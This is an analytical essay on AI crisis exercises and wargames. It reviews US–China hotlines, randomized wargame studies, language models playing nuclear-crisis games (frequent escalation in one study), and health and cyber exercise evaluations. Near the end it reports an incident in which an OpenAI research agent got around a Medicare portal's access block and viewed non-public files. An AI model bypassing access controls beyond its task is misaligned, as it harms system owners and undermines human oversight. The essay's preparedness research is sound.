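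A hotline can also go unanswered. During the balloon crisis of 2023, China declined an American call on the Defense Telephone Link. Its defence ministry later explained that the United States, by shooting the balloon down, had failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue. China thus treated the conversation as something the United States had to earn, while the Americans thought it was most necessary when relations were bad.

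Kimmel fears that an AI hotline could go unused for the same reason. Organisers could simulate this by having the first call go unanswered. The calling team would have to decide whether the silence meant guilt, confusion or an order from above, and the other team would have to say what would have persuaded it to answer. A call between technical staff about an agent's fingerprints might be easier to accept than one between ministers, because taking it would not look like a political gesture. Xiao similarly suggests emergency contact points in the relevant agencies.

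Political shocks can also stop the talks governments would use to prepare an exercise. Kimmel lists the 1999 American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, the 2001 collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese jet, and Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, after which China suspended several military, law enforcement and climate dialogues.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, reply that some talks last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. They propose a standing body to define incidents, share information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They model it on the two militaries' consultations on safety at sea, which have lasted since 1998. But those consultations were among the talks China cancelled in August 2022, and they did not resume until April 2024, a gap of twenty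 months, which is long for a field that changes as fast as AI.

In a more hopeful example, Trump and Xi met three days after Washington tightened its controls on AI chips on 16 November 2026, even as a spying scandal was unfolding around the chip company Nvidia. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the mood as warm. Both leaders wanted the meeting for other reasons, including trade, so it is weak evidence about a crisis over Taiwan. The governments could prepare for such a crisis by agreeing now to keep the incident channel, and the drills that keep it working, even if they suspend everything else.

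### Preventing a crisis or managing one

Some of these disputes come from different ideas about what makes a relationship safe. American officials usually assume that incidents will happen and want procedures to keep them small. Chinese officials have put more weight on preventing incidents, which in their view often means that the United States should stop actions that provoke incidents, such as surveillance flights near China's coast. American officials say that Chinese officials have compared crisis procedures to giving a seat belt to a speeding driver.

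The seat belt comparison partly applies to AI, since a hotline could lead companies to take more risks. But careful companies can have accidents too, and a Chinese company's agent could cause the next one, so Beijing needs a hotline as well.

An exercise could address both concerns by borrowing the third step of RAND's "Day After" method. After playing the crisis, the American and Chinese players would go back six months in the scenario and discuss what each country could have done to prevent it. The exercise would then cover both the causes that the Chinese players want to discuss and the procedures that the Americans want. The organisers would have to keep the two parts separate, because a team that blames the other during play may refuse to help end the crisis.

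Players would also need to agree on terminology. Kimmel warns that when Chinese leaders call for "secure and controllable" AI, they may mean protecting the country's own technology from foreign threats as well as protecting users. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary addressed this by comparing each government's existing definitions without merging them. For an exercise, the most important entry would be "incident", and a few worked examples would probably be more useful than a definition.

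### More than two governments

A multinational exercise can sometimes bring rivals together when a bilateral one would be too awkward. Chatham House and AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, planned an AI crisis exercise in Geneva for 7 July 2026, and the UN system planned one of its own for May. Judging whether either exercise helped governments prepare would require knowing which governments sent serving officials, whether Americans and Chinese played in the same room, and what each team decided before and after hearing from the others.

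Adding more players has drawbacks. A Chinese official may be less candid in front of fifteen delegations than in front of one, and fifteen teams sharing a few hours would each have little time to speak. UN staff playing alone could usefully rehearse their own agencies' response, but would learn little about how the US or Chinese government would treat them.

However, responding to some AI emergencies will require more countries than the two largest powers. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government data portal, a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Canberra. A good multinational scenario could start with an American agent, running on computers in Singapore, getting into an Australian hospital network. The American team would have to decide whom to call first, and the Chinese team would have to decide how long to wait for a call.

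## Controlled experiments with wargames

The experts in the Thailand talks changed their agenda after a role-play, but they might have done so without it. To measure the effect of one feature of a crisis, researchers have to run the same game many times, vary only that feature, and assign players to versions at random.

Suppose organisers want to know whether a tested telephone number makes Avaria's team more likely to call Belmora in the invented payments crisis. They recruit 60 teams and draw lots to give 30 of them the number. Everything else is identical, down to the wording of the intelligence notes. If 18 of the teams with the number call and only 9 of the others do, the number probably explains the difference. In a single game, a call might have been due to a talkative finance minister, but drawing lots spreads such players across both groups. If the number had no effect, a gap this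 large would occur by chance in only a few per cent of such experiments.

In *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider recommend wargames for studying events that are too rare or too secret to yield much data. They argue that games resemble real decision-making more closely than other methods do. Researchers can run new games or study the records of old ones, but only new games allow random assignment.

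Experiments also have to be rigid. If Belmora's players could respond, the 60 games would soon diverge and the Avarian teams would no longer face the same situation. Many designers therefore leave out the opposing players, which is a serious limitation for studying how two governments would deal with each other.

### Human players and nuclear weapons

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested whether cyber weapons make nuclear war more likely. They ran a wargame with 580 people in 115 teams, each playing the cabinet of "Our State". In the first scenario, a nuclear-armed neighbour stirs up an uprising in a disputed region and claims the territory. In the second, it invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. They randomly assigned each team one of four conditions: a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons,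 a similar weakness in the team's own nuclear system, both, or neither. Each team then wrote a plan, choosing from 16 possible actions.

Many scholars had expected fear of the weakness to push governments into striking first. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, and all of them had the cyber weapon. Nuclear use was more common among teams with the weapon and no weakness (21 per cent) than among teams with both (11 per cent).

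Nine per cent is about nine teams. If half of all teams had the cyber weapon and it made no difference, the chance that all nine would be in that half is about 1 in 500 (½⁹), so the weapon probably did matter. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent could be a difference of about three teams, which is too few to interpret.

The players seem to have been overconfident. The organisers described the cyber weapon and the weakness in nearly identical, hedged language, but players relied on the weapon and sometimes played down the weakness. In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway. The weakness mostly made teams more cautious about using nuclear weapons, but some responded by letting junior commanders launch them or by automating the launch. A government that suspected an AI agent had got into its command systems might make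 the same mistake and give up human control to protect its forces.

Expertise didn't prevent this overconfidence, since both students and nuclear and cyber specialists used the weapon. Schneider and colleagues leave a detailed comparison of experts with other players to future research. They ran the game in countries including Norway, Thailand and Argentina, and 29 per cent of the players were not American. But every team played Our State, so the players never had to respond to a real opponent.

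*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) describes a game closer to an AI emergency. In it, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the American president during a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. A US carrier group had a new AI weapon, and the organisers randomly varied whether teams were told it had higher or lower accuracy and whether its crew was well or badly trained. In the second move, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams learned that China wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

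China's attitude affected what the experts recommended, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. If random assignment divided the teams evenly, each comparison was between 24 teams and 24 others, so it could have missed anything but a large effect. Still, the result suggests that a government's response to an AI accident depends heavily on what it thinks the other side wants. In the game, the organisers told the players what China wanted. A real cabinet would have to work it out, and having met Chinese officials in an earlier exercise might help.

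*SIGNAL* is an online game in which players lead rival countries and can respond to each other. *Evidence of the unthinkable* describes an experiment that used the game, and a survey based on its scenarios, to study "tailored" nuclear weapons, which are designed for limited strikes. Tailored weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but this effect was weaker in the game. This may be because a player who escalates has to face the opponent's next move, while someone filling in a survey does not. Organisers who send officials a questionnaire to save money will probably get different answers than they would from a game, though neither method can be checked against a real nuclear war.

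Serving officials are hard to recruit for experiments, but archives contain records of games they played. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Pauly examined 26 American political-military games, concentrating on those from 1958 to 1972. The players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against countries that had none. This matches the caution that a participant described to WGBH after the Berlin period.

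Pauly's study is observational, because he could not choose the players or assign them to different versions of a game. The scenario, the players and the year all changed from game to game. His evidence that officials held back is therefore stronger than his evidence for why they did. Some may have been reluctant to start a nuclear war, even in a game, in front of colleagues who would remember it.

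### Language models as players

Wargames with human players take months to organise, but language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can play hundreds in a few hours. Researchers have used the models as cheap substitutes for people. They have also used these games to learn how the models themselves behave, because governments may soon ask them for advice in a crisis.

Results from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. Lamparth and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the Taiwan game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The simulated players hardly disagreed with one another, and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises another early experiment,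 in which all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight concessions available, even when losing.

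This figure is not comparable with the 9 per cent of human teams that used nuclear weapons in Schneider and colleagues' second scenario. Each human team made one decision in that scenario, whereas Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn, or about 31 choices per game. If each choice had carried an independent 9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 95 per cent of games (1 − 0.91³¹) would have included it. Choices in a crisis affect each other, so this calculation does not show that the models were as restrained as the humans. But a long game gives players many chances to escalate, so a large share of games can include nuclear use even if players seldom choose it. A fair comparison would have people play Payne's game.

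The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. An all-out nuclear strike could therefore win the game, though few real leaders would expect one to bring victory. The two sides also had no hotline. Each saw the other's announcement only after both had acted, so they could not negotiate a pause before the next move.

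GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the two effects. Organisers who announce the last turn may still get a dramatic ending that the crisis itself would not have produced. The game also included random accidents. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action that an accident then escalated.

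In a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, another group of researchers suggested that models escalate because of the objectives they are given. In their first test, two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute set their own goals and avoided war. They avoided it again after the researchers gave one of them, Red, tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear war.

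An earlier experiment with free-form moves gives this explanation some support. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) had models play the leaders of two fictional countries. They varied only the leaders' goals and ran each version 20 times.

| Game | Players' goals or rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Territory for escalating further than the opponent | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of 21 games |
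| War on the Rocks, first two tests | Both sides set their own goals | No war |
| War on the Rocks, third test | Red must settle the dispute on its terms | Nuclear use |
| Hogan and Brennen | Both avoid war at all costs | Armed conflict in 1 of 20 runs |
| Hogan and Brennen | One avoids war, one accepts it | Armed conflict in 4 of 20 runs |
| Hogan and Brennen | Both accept war for national goals | Armed conflict in 14 of 20 runs |

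The gap between 1 and 4 conflicts could be chance, but the jump to 14 almost certainly isn't. This contradicts Lamparth and colleagues' finding about pacifists and sociopaths less than it might seem to, because they described the players' personalities, while Hogan and Brennen gave the players goals.

The War on the Rocks article presents its explanation as a hypothesis because each version of the game was run only a few times. Players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu as in Payne's game, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer the competing explanation that models learn from texts with a lot about threats and nuclear strategy and comparatively little about de-escalation. Both explanations could be partly right. An experimenter could run four versions of one game, with and without an explicit objective and with and without a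 menu, and repeat them with several models. More runs with a single model would not remove a bias that affects every run.

Other recent games have produced milder results. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus) the same briefings and choices as groups of students at American universities. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation, stability and reducing risk, although their actions became more severe in the second round.

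In the first round, the models made the same choices as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, they did so 16 to 33 per cent of the time. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would match the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The models were therefore poor predictors of what these students would do once a crisis had developed. But only one group of students played each country, and a second group might have disagreed with the first almost as often as the models did. Solopova and colleagues would need several human groups in each role to tell how much of the disagreement came from the models.

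Results about particular models, including Payne's, also go out of date quickly. Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* proposed that the US and Chinese governments test AI systems for dangerous advice before using them in a crisis. The proposal is sensible, but some of the paper's evidence came from older models, such as Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, answering set questions. Governments should repeat such tests whenever they change the model.

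### Who should play an absent rival

When a rival will not take part, organisers can ask experts to play it, as in the Berlin games, or use a language model. A panel can also discuss a rival's likely behaviour without playing a full game. In October 2025, the Hoover Institution held a public discussion in which experts from American institutions considered plausible AI crises between the United States and China.

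An American who has spent years negotiating with Chinese officials can explain why Chinese leaders might refuse a call and answer follow-up questions. But such experts may share the US government's assumptions about China, and they cost money and are seldom available for dozens of runs.

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a wargame in which 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played against a Russia run by an AI model. The report, *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), calls the model "ChatGPT 4.0". The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. Each turn, the participants tried to agree on a joint response, and the model then made one decision for Russia.

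When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. In response, some attachés wanted to keep up the pressure and others wanted restraint. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found much of the model's behaviour recognisable, but the experts thought it was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or a personal threat from one leader to another, and its government worked without confusion or delay.

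The instructions partly explain this, because the organisers had told the model to count the risks of escalation against an action. The models in Payne's game escalated under rules that rewarded it. Different models played the two games, so the rules may not be the only reason for the contrast, but an organiser could apparently make the simulated Russia reckless or careful by changing the scoring. The George Mason model also made factual mistakes, including asserting a legal right to a "Scientific Safety Zone" under a maritime treaty that doesn't provide for one, as the Latvian attaché pointed out.

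Human experts are probably better when players need to understand a rival's reasons, while a model is useful for trying the same plan against many possible responses. Either can reveal disagreements among allies, as the attachés discovered. But Wolfe acknowledges that it is inherently difficult to check whether the model acted like the real Russia. The judges could say whether its behaviour seemed familiar, but a convincing stereotype would also have seemed familiar.

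Neither substitute can create a shared expectation with the real rival, because the rival takes no part in the game. After the Arctic game, the attachés might expect Russia to keep any confrontation below open war, but Russia has not promised this and doesn't know they expect it. The attachés also didn't meet a Russian they could call.

A game in which a model stands in for a rival country could even leave the players worse off, because a model instructed to be careful could lead them to hold back against a rival that will not. Organisers could reduce this danger by showing the model's decisions to experts from the rival country, perhaps in a Track 2 dialogue, and asking where they seem wrong. The experts may not be candid, but they could correct some errors, and both sides would then have discussed the same imagined crisis.

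### Whether playing together changes later behaviour

These studies measure what players choose during a game, and in several of them players had no human opponent. None of them tests whether people who play through a crisis together later trust each other more or reach agreements faster.

Negotiation experiments come closer to testing whether earlier contact helps people reach agreement. In *Schmooze or Lose* (2002), Morris, Nadler and colleagues had students bargain by email, some of them after a short telephone call to get acquainted. The pairs who had talked first did better, which supports the idea that even brief contact helps. But the students bargained soon after the call and could decide for themselves. Officials who meet at an exercise might not meet again for years, and would then have to follow their governments' instructions.

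A better test would follow the same people from one crisis to another:

1. Recruit mid-level or recently retired officials from two countries and pair each with someone from the other country by lot.
2. Randomly assign the pairs to three groups. One plays a crisis together and debriefs jointly, one plays it separately and swaps written reports, and one spends the same number of hours in an ordinary meeting about AI.
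3. Six months later, give every pair a new crisis and two hours to reach an agreement by exchanging messages.
4. Before they start, ask each person privately how likely the other is to hold back, then compare the answer with what the other does.

The third group has an ordinary meeting because officials might get on better simply from having met. If the pairs who played together did no better than this group, governments could save the cost of a game. The private predictions matter because more trust is not always an improvement. It can leave a player unprepared for an attack that a warier player would have expected.

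The experiment would have to be large. Suppose half the pairs from the ordinary meetings reach an agreement, and the organisers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase to 70 per cent. With the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms, the standard formula gives 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.2², or about 90 pairs per group. Three groups would need 540 people, slightly fewer than the 580 who played Schneider and colleagues' game. The organisers should recruit more, since some officials would not return after six months.

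Ministers will not take part in such numbers, and officials who volunteer may already be unusually friendly to the other side. But governments could build a small experiment into training they already planned. If Washington and Beijing had 20 pairs of duty officers to train for the incident channel, they could choose ten pairs by lot to play together first. A surprise drill for all 20 pairs would then show whether officers who had played together warned each other sooner than those still waiting. With so few pairs, only a very large difference would be convincing, so the governments would have to repeat the comparison with each new group of officers.

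## Follow-up studies of exercises and real emergencies

Until somebody runs that experiment, the best substitute is to ask people who faced a real emergency soon after rehearsing one whether the exercise helped. Most such studies cover health services, because hospitals run exercises often and sometimes have to use what they practised.

### What researchers usually measure

Researchers often evaluate training using four levels set out by the American educationalist Donald Kirkpatrick: whether participants liked the training, whether they learned anything, whether they later behaved differently, and whether results improved. A government that pays for a crisis exercise wants better results, but organisers can more easily measure whether participants liked it, using a form they fill in at the end.

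*Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports participants' answers on feedback forms after a tabletop exercise. In the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85 per cent of participants agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. No emergency had yet tested whether they were right, and people who have just spent hours on an exercise tend to rate it generously.

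Elena Skryabina, a researcher at Public Health England, led a 2017 review of health exercises. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (2025) re-examined 86 studies from that review, along with 353 results from a new search. The reviewers read 118 studies in full and kept 15. They selected studies for their relevance to public health agencies, so those they excluded were not necessarily of poor quality. One of the 15 covered 31 tabletop exercises that RAND researchers had developed with American health departments. That study drew on participants' evaluations, debriefs and after-action reports, so its evidence is mostly the opinions of players and organisers.

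Studies like these report that exercises improve people's knowledge of emergency plans and their own roles. In several of them, participants named discussion and networking as the most valuable part of a tabletop. It is much less clear whether any of this helps in a real emergency. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) cites only a few earlier attempts to find out and calls them descriptive and lacking in rigour.

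Large emergencies are rare, which makes follow-up studies difficult. According to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, the United States spent well over $20 billion on health security between 2002 and 2014, but there were too few emergencies for researchers to test statistically which preparations worked.

One of the earlier attempts at follow-up concerns the terrorist attacks in Paris on the evening of 13 November 2015. That morning, the city's emergency medical services had rehearsed their response to shootings at several sites. Doctors who described the response in The Lancet valued their preparation, but some of those who had rehearsed at first mistook the real attack for another exercise.

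### The Manchester Arena bombing

Skryabina and colleagues studied the effects of two exercises that health services in Greater Manchester held a week apart in March 2017, less than three months before the Manchester Arena bombing. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop for 108 people, mainly commanders, about an emergency with some 400 casualties. Exercise Socrates ran in real time, with 187 simulated casualties from a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport. Both used a new plan, still in development, for distributing casualties among hospitals. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Arena, and 116 others needed hospital treatment.

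Later that year, 86 health workers answered the researchers' survey. Nearly all of them had responded to the Manchester bombing. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The table gives some of their average ratings, where higher is better.

| Question | Had exercised | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Own training | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Own performance | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |
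| Organisation's external communication | 3.42 | 3.64 |
| Clear about own main role | 92% | 90% |

Of 18 comparisons like these, only the one on people's own training showed a statistically significant difference. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If exercises had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one of the 18 showing a difference that significant would be only about 2 per cent.

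People who had taken part in exercises therefore felt better trained but rated their performance only 0.12 points higher than those who had not. The survey was too small to rule out a real benefit, and the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.2 points in favour of those who had not taken part and 0.5 points in favour of those who had. Participants may also have helped their colleagues, in which case comparing the two groups would understate the benefit. One interviewee said that consultants who had missed the exercises were glad to work beside somebody who knew what to do.

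The 21 interviews are more informative than the ratings, because people described specific things they had done. Socrates had given managers enough confidence in the unfinished plan to use it on the night. The plan set how many patients each hospital would take, so ambulance controllers didn't have to phone each hospital to ask. One interviewee remembered arriving to find colleagues from Socrates: "we looked at each other and went, okay, we've done this." The same person kept operating-theatre space free for head injuries and was certain they would have decided differently without the exercise.

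This comes close to the shared expectations that joint AI exercises are supposed to create, though everyone worked in one country's health system. The plan also saved time by making some calls unnecessary. Two governments could do the same by agreeing on a first step, such as preserving a rogue agent's logs, that each would take on receiving a warning, without waiting for ministers to talk.

The tabletop exercise, Elsa, seems to have helped less than the real-time exercise, Socrates. Of the 28 respondents who had taken part in Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 who had taken part in Elsa. The organisers had designed Elsa for commanders, whereas most respondents had hands-on roles, which may explain part of the gap. Still, most published AI exercises are discussions, and the Manchester results are a reason to follow them with exercises more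 like Socrates.

That need not be expensive. Socrates used the Emergo Train System, in which staff work through simulated casualties without actors or real ambulances. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on such methods. According to a Columbia University summary of the review, the system creates time pressure and coordination problems similar to a live drill's at much lower cost. In an exercise for an AI emergency, duty officers in two capitals could sort through simulated agent logs in real time and decide what to send each other.

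The benefits of exercises may not last. The Manchester exercises took place only two months before the bombing, and one person who set up a control room that night could not say whether they would have managed as well after six months. By then, some of the people they had practised with might also have changed jobs.

Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. That description is too strong for a study that relies on volunteers' accounts of their own work, although others can check that the new plan was used. Three of the researchers worked for Public Health England's emergency department when the exercises took place, but they did not help run them.

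Hospital staff used a plan they had practised, but other parts of the response went badly. The public inquiry into the bombing found that the fire service took more than two hours to reach the arena and that the police duty officer, who had to coordinate much of the early response, was overburdened. Winchester Accord, a police exercise held a year earlier, had exposed this problem with the duty officer's role, but the police had not fixed it.

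### Countries that exercised together

*Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* (2014) reports that countries in Asia, the Middle East and Africa could develop and run exercises together. It also cites earlier work in which countries that had exercised with their neighbours said this had improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic.

This is encouraging, but a health ministry that has spent money and staff time on joint exercises has reason to say they worked. It would be useful to know which calls officials made in 2009 and whether they would have made them without the exercises. The Middle East Consortium on Infectious Disease Surveillance would be a particularly good case to study, because it links Israeli, Jordanian and Palestinian health officials, whose governments are often in conflict.

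The same paper cites research that associates regular exercises with better responses to health threats. Some of this association could arise because well-run organisations exercise more. Imagine 100 health ministries, half of them well run. The well-run ones handle a pandemic successfully 80 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent, and exercises make no difference to either. If 40 of the well-run ministries exercise but only 10 of the others do, the results look like this:

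| | Well-run successes | Other successes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ministries that exercise | 32 of 40 | 4 of 10 | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| 50 that do not | 8 of 10 | 16 of 40 | 24 of 50 (48%) |

Exercising appears to raise the success rate by 24 percentage points even though it had no effect. Researchers could reduce this error by measuring each ministry's preparedness before its first exercise, then comparing ministries that started at a similar level.

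Participants rated the exercises in the paper lowest for identifying key gaps. Perhaps people are reluctant to point out a colleague's weaknesses, particularly in front of foreign visitors. Organisers could ask each delegation to name its worst gap privately, then have the group discuss the combined list without saying which delegation named which gap.

### Cyber exercises across borders

Governments have run international cyber exercises for two decades, and these resemble AI emergencies more closely than pandemic exercises do. In Locked Shields, which a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia runs every year, national teams earn points for keeping simulated networks working under attack. Points are a better measure of performance than participants' opinions, but a team can also gain them by getting better at the exercise itself.

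Cyber Storm is the American government's exercise series, which includes foreign partners. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, examined how the Department of Homeland Security had followed up on the first exercise, held two and a half years earlier. The department had drawn up 66 follow-up activities and finished most of them, but 23 were still in progress or only planned. This is a better record than Britain's after Exercise Cygnus, though finishing the activities does not necessarily improve the response to an attack.

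European Union member states launched a lasting institution, the Cyber Crisis Liaison Organisation Network (CyCLONe), during a tabletop exercise on 29 September 2020. CyCLONe connects national cyber authorities. The exercise, Blue OLEx, was held online for the people who would manage a large cyber crisis.

The CyCLONe network was launched during the Blue OLEx 2020 exercise but came out of earlier work. *CyCLONe launched during Blue OLEx 2020* (2020), by the Dutch government's security coordinator (NCTV), attributes the network to a working group led by France and Italy. The European Commission's *EU countries test their ability to cooperate* (2020), a press release from the same day, calls the exercise a milestone towards finishing procedures that the group was already developing.

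There is better evidence that the first Blue OLEx, in 2019, helped lead to CyCLONe, the EU's cyber crisis network. According to ENISA's *Blue OLEx 2020*, a statement from the EU's cybersecurity agency, the exercise "underlined the need" for a level of crisis management between technicians and political leaders. But the Commission had already described such a level in its 2017 blueprint for cyber crises. In Industrial Cyber's *EU, ENISA, member states join forces on Blue OLEx ’23 tabletop exercises*, the network's Spanish chair traced CyCLONe to a 2019 seminar in Madrid, whose first conclusion was that Europe needed an exercise to develop that level. France and Spain then proposed Blue OLEx.

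Officials had set up the exercise to develop this level, so they were unlikely to conclude that they could manage without that level. The exercise may have persuaded some doubtful governments, but showing this would require a record of a government that changed its mind because of it. It may also have introduced people who later worked together in the network.

Eunews' *Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a September 2026 report in which the European Court of Auditors found that, six years after CyCLONe's launch, nobody had formally defined how it should work with the EU's network of national technical response teams. National security laws also restricted what members could tell each other. Connecting technicians with decision-makers was a main reason for creating CyCLONe, but further rounds of Blue OLEx had evidently not settled how to do it. The auditors' finding is stronger evidence than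 a participant survey because the auditors did not organise the exercises.

Europe also runs a much larger exercise, Cyber Europe. About 5,000 experts from the EU, Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine took part in June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Rail and port attacks drive EU’s first cyber defence test*. The 2026 exercise was the first EU-wide test of a crisis plan revised in 2025. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* describes a scenario with trains stranded at borders, cargo stuck in ports and ransomware in ticketing systems.

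That autumn, real attacks by hackers disabled refrigerators in shops and blood banks in France and eight other countries, according to El Balad's *وكالة أوروبية*, an Arabic summary of a Euronews report. ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, said that recent events had exposed operational shortcomings and the need to share information in time. The hackers chose different targets from those in the exercise, but participants had practised sharing information in June. The practice seems not to have solved the problem, though it is unclear whether the response would have been worse without it.

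On 22 October the European Commission detected an AI-driven attack on its systems. The Paypers' *EU Commission confirms AI-driven cyberattack* relays a Politico report that the Commission convened its highest internal crisis body. The article doesn't mention CyCLONe, but an attack on one institution might not have required the network, and its members may consult each other without telling journalists. ENISA could settle whether CyCLONe has been useful by publishing when the network's members met over real incidents, who asked for each meeting and what they did differently afterwards.

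### The Medicare breach and the AI games

The AI incidents of 2026 offer an early check on what players in AI games predicted. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company reviewed its models' earlier activity and found that one had also got into an Australian government website in June.

OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending. When a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the restriction. It viewed non-public material, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

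The dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released in November.

| Date | What happened | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 29 |
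| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 1 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, inform Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 4 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 4 |

The players in the FlowGPT games had warned that governments would depend on what developers chose to tell them, and in this case they were right. Australia's own systems missed the breach, and the government learned of it only when OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI explained the delay after August by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the company later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

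The warning was an easy prediction, though, because governments can't watch a company's internal tests. Many people who had never played a game would have expected the same thing. The games would deserve more credit if players had predicted something specific, such as how many weeks a company would investigate before telling a foreign government. Organisers could easily collect such forecasts at the end of each session and check them against later incidents.

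FlowGPT players had also wanted thresholds for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Services Australia rated the breach "low" in impact, which was reasonable because it had done little harm. But *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese saying that Australia had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. An agent had got past a government's controls without anyone telling it to, which matters even when the files are unimportant. A threshold based on hospitals turning patients away would have missed this case too, so governments probably need a second one based on what the AI system did.

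Most of the games start when the news reaches senior officials. In Canberra the news took nine days to reach them, partly because the agency checked the inbox only once a day and a weekend fell in between. When someone in the minister's office asked on 19 September whether the agency had brought in the AI Safety Institute, its security chief replied that it had not. Ministers playing a tabletop exercise would not have discovered these problems, because the organisers would have given them the news at the start. A drill in which OpenAI sent a test warning to the usual address would have exposed the first delay within two days.

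Contact between senior leaders did not help. Bot Mutiny, citing The Guardian, reports that Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met Altman earlier in September and said Altman had not mentioned the breach. Altman may not have known about it. It would have been more useful for the OpenAI engineers who found the problem to talk to the Australians who could take the portal offline.

Information Age's account of those nine days mentions no plan or contact that came from an exercise. Officials may still have used one, since a journalist reading their emails might not have recognised it. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the government has set up a taskforce to examine whether its procedures suit AI incidents. That review would be a good chance to find out whether officials used any plans or contacts from exercises.

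The taskforce could ask everyone who handled the warning which exercises they had attended, whom they called and how they knew that person. It could then compare officials who had attended exercises with those who had not, although in a single incident the two groups would probably be too small, and their jobs too different, to support a firm conclusion. If other governments asked the same questions after their own incidents, researchers could combine the answers. They could also check people's memories against emails and call logs, which record who contacted whom and when.
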